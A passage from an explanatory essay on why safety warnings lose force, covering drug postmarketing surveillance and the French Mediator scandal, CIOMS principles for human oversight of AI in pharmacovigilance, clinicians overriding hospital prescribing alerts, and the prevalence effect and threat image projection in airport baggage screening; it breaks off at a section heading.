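Under-reporting makes this harder because it is uneven. The ratio would be unaffected if doctors reported the same share of every kind of reaction to every drug. But they are much more likely to report a dramatic reaction on the second day of a new treatment than the slow worsening of a common disease in someone who has taken the same pills for ten years. Many would never suspect the pills in the second case. Some doctors who do suspect a drug may also have reasons not to report it. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* describes repercussions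 that 11 clinicians faced after reporting severe reactions. Eleven cases cannot show how common such repercussions are, but the clinicians' colleagues may well have noticed them and could be deterred from reporting.

### How long the warnings take

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and FDA safety communications. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs, or 32 per cent, had at least one of these events. There were 123 events in total, of which only 3 were withdrawals. For the 71 drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for a quarter of them it was 6 years or more. Drugs approved through the FDA's accelerated pathway had events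 at about twice the rate of other drugs.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives a median of 8 years from a drug's launch to the first report of the reaction, and 18 years to the first withdrawal in any country. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4 and 10 years. The paper also found shorter delays for more recent launches. This is encouraging but partly an effect of the method, because a recently launched drug can appear in a list of withdrawn drugs only if it was withdrawn quickly.

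Newer figures need the same care. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, of which 69 per cent had a safety action, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so the median is not directly comparable with theirs, which was about twice as long. Six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons. In *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases approved between 1999 and 2018, the average time to a first serious safety event was 4.0 years, close to Downing and colleagues' 2017 figure.

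All of these numbers combine the time a harm takes to become visible with the time people take to respond to it. The study of severe reactions that also described the 11 clinicians partly separates the two. It examined 13 new warnings, which came a median of 7 years after approval. In ten of those cases, the regulator changed the label in the year of the first published report of the reaction or the year after. For these drugs, at least, most of the delay seems to have been in recognising the problem and publishing it. The French drug Mediator, however, stayed on sale even though several people recognised the problem early.

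### Mediator

The French company Servier sold benfluorex, under the name Mediator, from 1976 to 2009. It was officially approved for use alongside diet in people with high levels of certain blood fats, or with diabetes and excess weight. It was also chemically related to two appetite suppressants that Servier made, fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine. In November 2010, France's health minister asked the government's social affairs inspectorate to find out what had gone wrong. The resulting report, *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011), is based on about a hundred interviews and forty years of files.

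Evidence linking benfluorex, sold by Servier as Mediator, to fenfluramine was available from the beginning. The body breaks benfluorex down completely, partly into norfenfluramine, the substance through which fenfluramine mainly works. At the recommended doses, Mediator produced about the same concentration of norfenfluramine in the blood as the appetite suppressants fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine. Even the name benfluorex was a clue, because the WHO gives the ending "-orex" to appetite suppressants. Servier tried to have the name changed and failed. The French committee that considered the drug in 1974 was uneasy enough to discuss special monitoring, but no monitoring followed.

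The best chance to stop Mediator came in 1995, when an international study that Servier had launched linked appetite suppressants to pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and fatal disease of the arteries of the lungs. The national pharmacovigilance commission decided to restrict "all appetite suppressants", but its members and the drug agency took this to mean drugs licensed for that use, which excluded Mediator. In the same months, the health ministry banned pharmacists from using 42 appetite suppressants in medicines they mixed themselves. The list included benfluorex, Mediator's active ingredient, yet pharmacists could still sell Mediator. Bensadon and colleagues report that nobody in the agency's evaluation department noticed the inconsistency.

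This resembles how nuclear inspectors came to treat "all material" as "declared material". In both cases, officials had a broad instruction and applied it only to what already had the right label. In France, however, some pharmacovigilance staff did examine the right drug. In May 1995 they opened an unofficial inquiry into benfluorex, sold as Mediator, because of its chemical relatives. France suspended the licences of the two relatives in 1997, but Mediator remained on sale for another twelve years.

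Other countries also had the information. Italy's drug agency raised doubts about benfluorex in 1998 and sent the European agency several well-documented reports, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La responsabilité de l'Agence européenne du médicament pointée du doigt*. Spain told the European agency about a patient with heart-valve disease in 2003. The French inspectors concluded that Mediator should have been off the market by 1999. *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?* reports that the drug stayed on the Italian market until 2004 and the Spanish market until 2005, and that from 2006 it was available only in France, Portugal and Cyprus.

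In 2006, France's public audit court, which has no medical role, criticized the drug agency for not reacting when Spain withdrew benfluorex, sold in France as Mediator. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'étrange confusion de l'ancien directeur de l'Afssaps*, the agency replied that Mediator was no longer on sale. The court was right to raise the issue, but the agency's answer was false, which anyone could have found out by checking in a pharmacy. Mediator stayed on sale for three more years.

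Servier's conduct is a large part of why so many warnings produced so little action. The company insisted for decades that benfluorex was a special case, and in 1999 it removed a revealing sentence about the drug's pharmacology from a document for the agency. In 2021, a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and of causing deaths and injuries, but not of fraud (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2023). In December 2023, the appeal court found it guilty of every offence charged, including fraud and improperly obtaining and renewing the drug's licence, according to Prescrire's *Mediator° disaster* (2024). The penalties came to €431 million, and Servier planned to appeal again, pharmaphorum reported in *Servier facing €431m penalties in new Mediator judgment*.

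The regulators had enough evidence to act despite the company's deception, and the first court fined the French regulator €303,000 for seriously failing in its duty. Each body held one piece of the evidence and had its own reason to think the decision belonged to somebody else. The medical cases were also ambiguous, because valve damage from benfluorex looks much like damage from rheumatic fever, which was common when many of these patients were young. A cardiologist could easily explain a single case without suspecting the drug. The agency also seems to have waited for proof of harm as though Mediator were a valuable medicine, although Bensadon and colleagues judged that it had no real therapeutic effectiveness. Modest evidence of harm should be enough to withdraw the licence of a drug that does little good.

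Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, and her colleagues ran their own study instead of waiting for other doctors' suspicions to accumulate. *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* (Frachon, Etienne and colleagues, 2010) reports a case-control study, which compares past use of a drug in patients who have a disease with past use in similar patients whose illness has another explanation. They took their findings to the agency before publication, which finally led it to suspend the drug's licence in November 2009. The European Medicines Agency recommended withdrawal throughout the EU the following month.

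France's public health insurer then traced hospital admissions, heart operations and deaths among people who had taken benfluorex in 2006, according to a minister's written answer to the Assemblée nationale. The insurer's records included patients whose doctors had never suspected the drug, and spontaneous reports by definition leave those patients out. The second inquiry by Bensadon, Marie and Morelle (2011), *Rapport sur la pharmacovigilance et gouvernance de la chaîne du médicament*, gave a range of 500 to 2,000 deaths attributable to the drug.

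A randomised trial has since supported the causal link. In *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex*, 82 diabetic patients on benfluorex developed new or worse valve leakage, compared with 33 on another drug (an odds ratio of about 3). The trial is good evidence that benfluorex damages valves, but it is weak evidence about how often the drug kills, because most of the leaks were slight and none caused symptoms.

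Mediator is a single disaster that people study because it went so badly, so it cannot show how well drug monitoring usually works. In their first report, Bensadon and colleagues warned against generalising hastily. Five months later, they concluded that the affair was unusual in some respects but had revealed failings that extended beyond it.

### Making people look again

Regulators have several ways to renew attention to a drug as interest in it fades. In the EU, under rules in force since 2012, a company must normally send regulators a periodic safety report every six months for a drug's first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. In each report, the company must weigh the drug's benefits against its risks again, even if no one has raised a concern. Many generic and long-established medicines are exempt unless regulators request a report.

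A licence also comes up for renewal after five years. Once renewed, it normally lasts indefinitely, although the regulator can require one more renewal if it has safety concerns. Leaflets for drugs with a new active ingredient carry a black triangle, usually for five years, as a request to doctors and patients to report any suspected side effects. The EU's AI Act similarly requires makers of high-risk AI systems to keep monitoring them after sale.

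These measures concentrate attention on a drug's early years, which is a reasonable use of limited staff because many problems appear then and a new drug has the shortest record. But some problems first appear after five years. In American figures from Downing and colleagues, at least a quarter of the drugs that had a safety event had their first one after six years or more. An older study, summarised in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that half of new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction. The same study put the chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal at 20 per cent over 25 years.

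More frequent renewals alone probably would not have caught Mediator. A 1975 European directive required governments to revalidate all their older drugs by 1990. France began in 1985 and finished in the late 1990s, so Mediator went through the kind of fresh examination that reformers often recommend, and it kept its licence. The appeal court later found that Servier had obtained licence renewals improperly. If reviewers start from the company's file and the previous decision, they mostly check whether the paperwork is consistent.

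An old drug can also become more dangerous because different people start taking it. Some doctors who specialised in weight loss prescribed Mediator for slimming, often for cosmetic reasons, and the appeal judges found that Servier knew this, according to extracts published by Prescrire. The French agency could have required a full review whenever a chemically related drug lost its licence or another country withdrew the same drug, rather than relying on a fixed schedule, which would not have revealed this use. Under such rules, it would have reviewed Mediator in 1997, 2004 and 2005. Officials might still have made the wrong decision, but they would have had to write down why they were leaving the drug on sale.

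### Fewer specialists and more software

The number of reports keeps growing and rose especially fast during the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns. Organisations already use AI to find duplicate reports, code drug names and decide which cases people should read first. In 2022, CIOMS convened its Working Group XIV to write principles for these uses of AI, and published them in December 2025. The draft drew more than 1,000 comments from 46 organisations, according to slides published by the European Medicines Agency.

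CIOMS distinguishes three forms of human oversight. A person can take part in every decision, monitor a system that runs mostly by itself, or decide whether and how to use the system at all. The amount of checking should depend on how much harm an undetected mistake could do. CIOMS holds that some human oversight is always necessary, and an organisation that leaves people out of a particular process should justify this with a risk assessment. It also warns reviewers about automation bias and how easily people miss very rare errors.

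CIOMS also suggests, more questionably, that an organisation could start with people reviewing a high percentage of a system's outputs, then gradually reduce the number or depth of checks as confidence grows. Some reduction is sensible, since the software would otherwise have little point, but small samples are poor at detecting rare errors. Suppose a model wrongly marks 1 serious report in 1,000 as not serious, and reviewers check 100 serious reports a month. They have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an error. If the model becomes five times worse, there is still a 61 per cent chance that a month's sample will contain no errors. As the error rate falls, reviewers need larger samples to notice a deterioration, but managers see less reason to pay for them.

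CIOMS proposes some protections. When developers modify a system, reviewers should concentrate on samples that the change could affect. A second model can run alongside the first to help check it. To counter complacency, CIOMS suggests exercises with mock data, or planting false positives in a training environment. This is close to a seeded test, but it omits the harder case, a real harm that the software misses, which is also the worst error in this field. Planting such misses in ordinary work would measure reviewers' vigilance better, because people pay more attention when they know they are being trained.

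The CIOMS working group expects organisations to need fewer people with pharmacovigilance expertise. It says some roles may become obsolete, leaving a workforce that is smaller, less varied and less experienced, and compares the effect to moving the work offshore. The specialists who remain should have less tedious work and more time for difficult cases, and will take on new jobs testing and monitoring the software. CIOMS recommends training them in data science and AI, and giving them a defined path for building skills.

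That may work well for people who already know how to judge whether a drug caused a reaction. It is less clear how their successors will learn. Routine reports are tedious, but newcomers presumably learn to recognise an unusual one by reading a few thousand of them. Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of plant supervisors applies here too.

Staff numbers also matter when the software fails. If a model starts to miss serious cases, one remedy CIOMS proposes is to have people review every case it has marked as not serious until somebody understands the fault. An organisation that has cut its staff to match the software's normal performance may have too few qualified people to do that. CIOMS wants business continuity plans to include critical AI systems, which would mean keeping some specialists the organisation does not need on an ordinary day. When CIOMS set up the group, its *Working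 Group XIV* page warned that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could eliminate what people add.

So far, software has replaced less human judgement than it could have. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*, a review from October 2026, reports that adoption has lagged behind the technology's capabilities because of problems with validation, governance and fitting it into people's work. FDA specialists cited in the review consider AI useful for sorting and coding reports, but want people to check its outputs before they are used in a regulatory decision. *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* (August 2026) concludes from its authors' recent experience that software can do only part of the reasoning. In their view, an assessment has to be an argument that convinces a human expert. This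 view is based on practice rather than a count of the harms that experts and software catch or miss together. It also assumes that there will still be experts who are hard to convince, which depends on how drug companies and regulators handle training and staffing over the next twenty years.

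## Hospital alerts: what happens when most warnings are dismissed

Many drug warnings reach doctors as pop-ups in the software they use to prescribe. Doctors see these pop-ups halfway through an order and usually dismiss them within seconds, whereas a drug safety specialist can spend days on a suspicious pattern. Researchers have been counting these dismissals since at least 2000, so there is an unusually good record of how people respond to warnings that are mostly unnecessary.

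### From rule to override

A prescribing alert is based on a rule, such as warning the doctor when a patient on the blood thinner warfarin is about to get aspirin as well. Hospitals often buy these rules in bulk from a vendor. When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it against the patient's record and interrupts with a pop-up if a rule applies. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list.

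*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that 92,272 orders at one hospital set off 7,098 alerts about drugs that may interact, and that doctors overrode 92 per cent of the alerts. The most common reason doctors gave was that they would monitor the patient (33 per cent), followed by that they would adjust the dose (27 per cent). Unless somebody checks, the hospital never learns whether they did so.

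The doctor rarely finds out whether the override was right. If the patient bleeds a week later, a colleague may treat the bleeding without knowing about the pop-up. If nothing happens, the doctor cannot tell a harmless combination from a lucky escape. The override itself has an immediate reward, because it lets the doctor get on with the job. Melissa Baysari, who studies these systems at the University of Sydney, suspects that this turns it into a habit, according to Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*

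Reviews find high override rates. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found a pooled override rate of 80 per cent for interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 per cent. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found a pooled rate of 90 per cent, and high rates even after hospitals had substantially cut the number of alerts. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, observed prescribers on three English heart wards overriding 69 per cent of 199 alerts.

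### Fifty-one alerts for one dangerous order

Much of this follows from the rarity of dangerous orders. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the software flags 99 per cent of dangerous orders and 5 per cent of safe ones. For every 1,000 orders, the expected number of alerts is

(1 × 0.99) + (999 × 0.05) = 0.99 + 49.95 ≈ 51.

Only about one of the 51 pop-ups, or 2 per cent, is real. A doctor who places 50 orders a day would see two or three pop-ups a day, and a real one about once every four working weeks. Dismissing every pop-up unread would be right 98 per cent of the time, but dismissing a real one might kill a patient.

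| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts per 1,000 orders | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 51 | 2% |
| 100% | 5% | 51 | 2% |
| 99% | 1% | 11 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 6 | 15% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 2 | 50% |

Making the software more sensitive hardly helps, because nearly all the alerts come from the 999 safe orders. It can even be worth missing some dangerous orders to reduce false alarms. If doctors act on 20 per cent of the real warnings when they see 51 alerts, and on 80 per cent when they see six, the quieter software would stop more than three times as many dangerous orders, even though it flags only 90 per cent of them. These response rates are invented, and the actual benefit depends on how much more attention people pay when alerts are rarer.

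Real interactions may be even less favourable than the example. Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, had pharmacists review over 2,000 patient charts at five Australian hospitals. They found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200, or 0.5 per cent, had harmed the patient. Some of the other warnings would still have been useful, since a doctor may reasonably want to avoid a risk that usually causes no harm. In *Drug-drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024), researchers who took each patient's circumstances into account judged 27 per cent of 15,860 potential interactions clinically relevant.

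### Does acceptance fall as alerts multiply?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations of alert fatigue. Too many uninformative alerts might overload clinicians, or clinicians might grow used to any alert they see for long enough. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years and included about 1.3 million reminders (e.g. to offer a vaccine) and 326,000 drug alerts.

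The results supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10 per cent less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

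The 30 per cent figure implies that a hospital could double the number of reminders without getting any more of them accepted. A clinician who gets two reminders per visit and accepts a quarter of them accepts one every two visits. At four reminders per visit, the same clinician would accept about 12 per cent, which is still about one every two visits. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the lower acceptance, which the study cannot prove because it compared different clinicians and did not change what anyone saw. Clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and may have better reasons to decline them, although the analysis adjusted for illness.

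Drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them, so acceptance could hardly fall further. This may also help explain why some other research, which Ancker and colleagues acknowledge, found no link between the number of alerts and the override rate.

Clinicians showed little sign of responding less to an alert as they got used to it. Of six new reminders, only one had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccines for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. However, these clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so any general habit of dismissing them may have formed before the study began. In an earlier trial of alerts about recruiting patients for research, acceptance fell from about 50 per cent to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

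The longest series of override rates comes from a narrowly targeted alert that appears when a doctor prescribes certain painkillers to a patient whose genes slow the drugs' breakdown. According to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors overrode 40 per cent of these alerts in 2020, 34 per cent in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024. Five years is short compared with the decades that matter for institutions, but these rates suggest that people can keep responding to a warning if it is specific enough.

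### Fatigue or good judgement?

Even when doctors override 90 per cent of alerts, many of those overrides are correct. Opioids commonly cause itching, and staff sometimes record a patient's itching as an allergy. An allergy warning then appears whenever a doctor orders an opioid for that patient, and an attentive doctor dismisses it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may also override an alert and then act on it, for example by ordering a heart tracing or stopping one of the drugs later. The software still records this as an override.

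Doctors overrode 60 per cent of the painkiller alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but the published totals imply that they overrode only about 4 per cent for everyone else. Doctors clicking without reading would not have produced a difference that large. It is less certain that they were right to override the alerts, because a patient who tolerated a short course may still be harmed by a longer one.

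To find out whether overrides are justified, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review them afterwards. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides. In every study that assessed allergy alerts, reviewers judged at least 63 per cent of the overrides appropriate, but for drug interaction alerts the figure ranged from 0 to 95 per cent. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed with each other, so the differences between studies probably come from the alerts and the criteria each study used.

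If alert fatigue keeps doctors from judging each alert on its merits, trivial warnings should affect how they handle a serious one. In a chart review described by Ancker and colleagues, experts identified interaction alerts that clinicians had wrongly overridden. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. The study was small, but it is better evidence of fatigue than any override rate because it shows useless warnings interfering with useful ones.

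### Removing, ranking and redesigning alerts

Interaction alerts as hospitals commonly use them do not seem to protect patients much. Baysari and colleagues found that alerts made no significant difference to clinically relevant interactions or to harm in the five Australian hospitals, two of which introduced electronic records with interaction alerts and three without. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies of 43,413 patients. Alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit.

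*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review from October 2025, is more favourable. It found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies and better patient outcomes in 7 of 10. However, it covers prescribing alerts in general, some of which may work much better than interaction warnings. Counting favourable studies also gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones.

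After one children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent, so acceptance doubled from 7 to 14 per cent. Deleting alerts can double the acceptance rate without changing any decision. If pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital deletes 500 that they always override, they will accept 70 of the remaining 500. The deletion still saves time, but to show that pharmacists are paying more attention, a study would have to count how many dangerous orders they stop.

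In a trial, nine Dutch intensive care units switched at different times, in random order, to software that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. *Computerised Decision Support Alerts for High-Risk Drug Combinations* reports that doctors then gave 12 per cent fewer of these combinations. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that patients also had better monitoring when a risky combination was unavoidable, and left intensive care sooner. Five of the units already had interaction alerts and four did not, so the trial mixes the effect of removing poor alerts with that of introducing good ones. It is still the best evidence here that a short, well-chosen list of alerts can help patients.

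Hospitals can also rank alerts by severity. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (August 2026) describes a system in which mandatory alerts stopped 97 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54 per cent and reminders 1 per cent. The figure for mandatory alerts mostly reflects how little choice the software leaves doctors, so a hospital needs to be very sure of any rule it enforces this way. Reminders seem the obvious alerts to remove, because staff saw 52,146 of them and only 517 led to a change.

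### Why nobody deletes a rule

Hospitals can be slow to remove alerts, even when cutting them seems sensible. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including doctors who receive alerts and committee members who approve them. The hospital has thousands of pop-up rules and retires between zero and two a month. At two a month, retiring 2,000 rules would take more than 80 years.

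Hospitals often add alert rules after an accident or a new regulation. Adding a pop-up is quicker and cheaper than fixing the underlying process, which might mean hiring pharmacy technicians. One committee member described the prevailing view as "over alerting is better than under alerting". Vendors also want complete lists so that nobody can fault them for an omission.

Incentives favor keeping an alert rule once it exists. Someone who deletes it may have to answer for the next patient it would have helped, while keeping it takes a few seconds of everyone else's time whenever it fires. At another large health system, 53,106 pop-ups a month took about 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds each. Baysari told Australian Pharmacist that adding alerts also moves responsibility from the hospital to the clinician, who is blamed for missing the one that mattered. The Australian researchers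 struggled to find hospitals willing to leave interaction alerts off, because everyone assumed the alerts worked.

At the Boston hospital, a team meets monthly to review alerts with very low acceptance, usually 1 per cent or less, and takes some of them back to the committees that approved them. Those committees are often reluctant to reverse their own decisions. The interviews come from one hospital, and most of the people invited did not reply, so those who did may have felt unusually strongly about alerts. But the incentives they describe would exist almost anywhere.

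### Owners, review dates and alert budgets

A hospital could start by giving each rule an owner, who answers for its false alarms as well as for the dangers it misses. The owner should be a post rather than a named person, because people leave. Somebody other than the committee that created the rule should decide whether to keep it. Ownership also matters when what a rule is based on changes. After the Boston hospital updated its policy on the dye it injects for scans, staff took months to check that the alerts matched.

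With a review date, a rule lapses unless someone makes a case for keeping it. Reviews also catch plain faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, from August 2025, fits such checks into quarterly meetings. One faulty alert was meant to remind doctors admitting a patient to check the patient's usual medicines, but it also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

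Reviewers can't judge an alert rule by its acceptance rate alone. In the example with 51 alerts, a perfect doctor would accept only 2 per cent, so a rule with an acceptance rate near a cut-off of 1 per cent could be either useless or working properly. Pharmacists would have to examine a sample of the overrides to tell which.

An alert budget caps how often the software may interrupt people, so a department that wants a new pop-up must give up an existing one or show that the new one matters more. The cap should apply to interruptions rather than rules, because one badly written rule can fire thousands of times. PDL, an Australian organisation to which pharmacists report incidents, has no fixed cap but follows a similar principle by limiting its warnings to frequent or serious problems. Khan and Schnipper note that nobody knows the optimal number of alerts, so any cap would be partly arbitrary.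 It would at least make the burden of a new alert visible to the people asking for it.

The Boston hospital already tests new alerts in "silent mode", where the rule runs for a few weeks without showing pop-ups. It could retire old alerts the same way, by hiding the pop-up while the rule keeps running and having a pharmacist check the orders it would have flagged. If dangerous orders increased, the hospital could switch the alert back on. If they did not, the committee would have evidence for deleting the rule.

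## Airport baggage screening: finding what is almost never there

Unlike prescribing doctors, who see too many warnings, airport baggage screeners have to raise the alarm themselves, and almost every bag they look at is harmless.

A screener studies an X-ray image of each bag and decides within seconds whether to let it through. If something looks wrong, colleagues usually search the bag by hand and test it for traces of explosive. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* lists guns, knives, home-made bombs, self-defence sprays and electric shock devices among the prohibited items. Many objects look very different in an X-ray from how they look to the eye, so screeners need training before they start and regularly afterwards.

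Ordinary work can't provide that training. A screener may never see a real bomb, and one who lets a knife through will probably never hear about it, because the passenger has no reason to mention it. Nor can an airport work out its staff's hit rate from its daily records, because they include the weapons screeners found but not the ones they missed.

### People miss more when targets are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search displays somewhat like the ones screeners see, and told them after each answer whether it was right. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. The volunteers also tended to answer faster just before a miss. The researchers proposed that a long run of correct "no" answers leads people to give up each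 search too soon.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the "no" key out of habit. They asked 20 people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, food, clothes and birds. Half had an extra key that reversed their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction key | Tools missed, with correction key |
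|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the group with the extra key had missed 27 per cent of the rarest tools, so most of those misses were slips that people noticed a moment later. If airports worked the same way, a button that recalled the last bag would be a cheap and effective remedy.

Other evidence suggests that slips are only part of the problem. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, report that people look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare, and a correction key does not help with an object nobody looked at. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. One was making people answer more slowly, which did not help. Only inserting short bursts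 of frequent targets, with feedback, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a later experiment in which 98 per cent of the simulated bags contained a target. People then gave more false alarms but did not rush their "yes" answers, so haste cannot be the whole explanation.

Training does not remove the effect. A 2013 experiment by Wolfe and others found it in newly trained airport screeners. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals fail to detect fake identity cards when fakes are rare.

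The effect also seems to apply to each kind of target separately. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game with 78 illegal items to find. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players have had less practice with the rarest items, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, a screener who is good at finding knives may be poor at finding rarer items such as bombs.

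### Wanting more evidence before saying yes

Like sensitivity, the criterion (how much evidence a person wants before reporting a problem) has a formula:

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

A *c* of zero means no leaning either way, and a higher value means more reluctance to say yes. Among Fleck and Mitroff's participants without the correction key, the average hit rate was 90 per cent when half the displays held a tool, with a false-alarm rate of 0.70 per cent. When only 2 per cent of displays held one, the rates were 69 per cent and 0.06 per cent. Sensitivity works out at about 3.7 in both conditions, while *c* rises from 0.59 to 1.37. Participants could tell tools from toys equally well in both conditions, but they were much less willing to report a tool when tools were rare. These estimates are rough because each condition produced only about half a dozen false alarms.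 A habit of pressing "no" would also produce the same pattern.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the shift in criterion as a consistent finding in this research but note that it often depends on feedback. In experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they were told after each answer whether they were right. Each time people are told they were right that nothing was there, they are reminded how rare the target is.

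Nobody tells an airport screener that the last hundred bags were harmless, but this lack of feedback probably doesn't keep screeners from missing rare items. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's study got no feedback either, and they still missed more of the rare tools, though they had been told before each set of displays how common tools would be. People probably respond to what they expect, wherever the expectation comes from, so screeners may be affected because they know that bombs are rare.

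### Putting fake weapons in real bags

Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener may take this seeded test several times an hour.

The software picks an X-ray image of a weapon from its library and merges it, at a random position, with the image of a bag going through the machine. The screener, who does not know which images the software has altered, either clears the bag or presses a button to report a threat. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger describe the messages that follow. The screener learns that they found a planted image, missed one, or raised an alarm when there was none. In the last case, colleagues search the bag.

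After finding a planted weapon, the screener has to examine the same bag again without it. This is a sensible precaution, because finding one target makes people less likely to report another in the same image, as Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains. The software records each hit and miss, and airports often total them every six months. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate is too low must take more training and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

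The planted images are also meant to improve detection by making threats more common and giving screeners feedback they would otherwise lack. Making threats more common probably helps only modestly. Airports plant images of weapons in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. That is far more common than real weapons, but about as rare as the tools in Fleck and Mitroff's hardest condition, where people missed 31 per cent of them. Feedback, and knowing that their performance is recorded, may help screeners more. In a related field, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

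There is better evidence that threat image projection works as a measurement. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one, given that some get easier images than others by luck. They used reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

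*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

About 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. About 400 would raise it to about 0.9, the level the researchers consider ideal when someone's job is at stake. The average screener saw 345 in six months, so even this busy system did not always provide enough images to judge individuals fairly.

The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on these tests, with the odds of success rising by nearly half for each standard deviation in the planted-image score. Screeners overall caught 79 per cent of the smuggled items, a lower share than they caught of the planted ones. An airport can therefore use planted images to compare screeners, but someone who finds 90 per cent of them may not find 90 per cent of real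 weapons.

### How the test wears out

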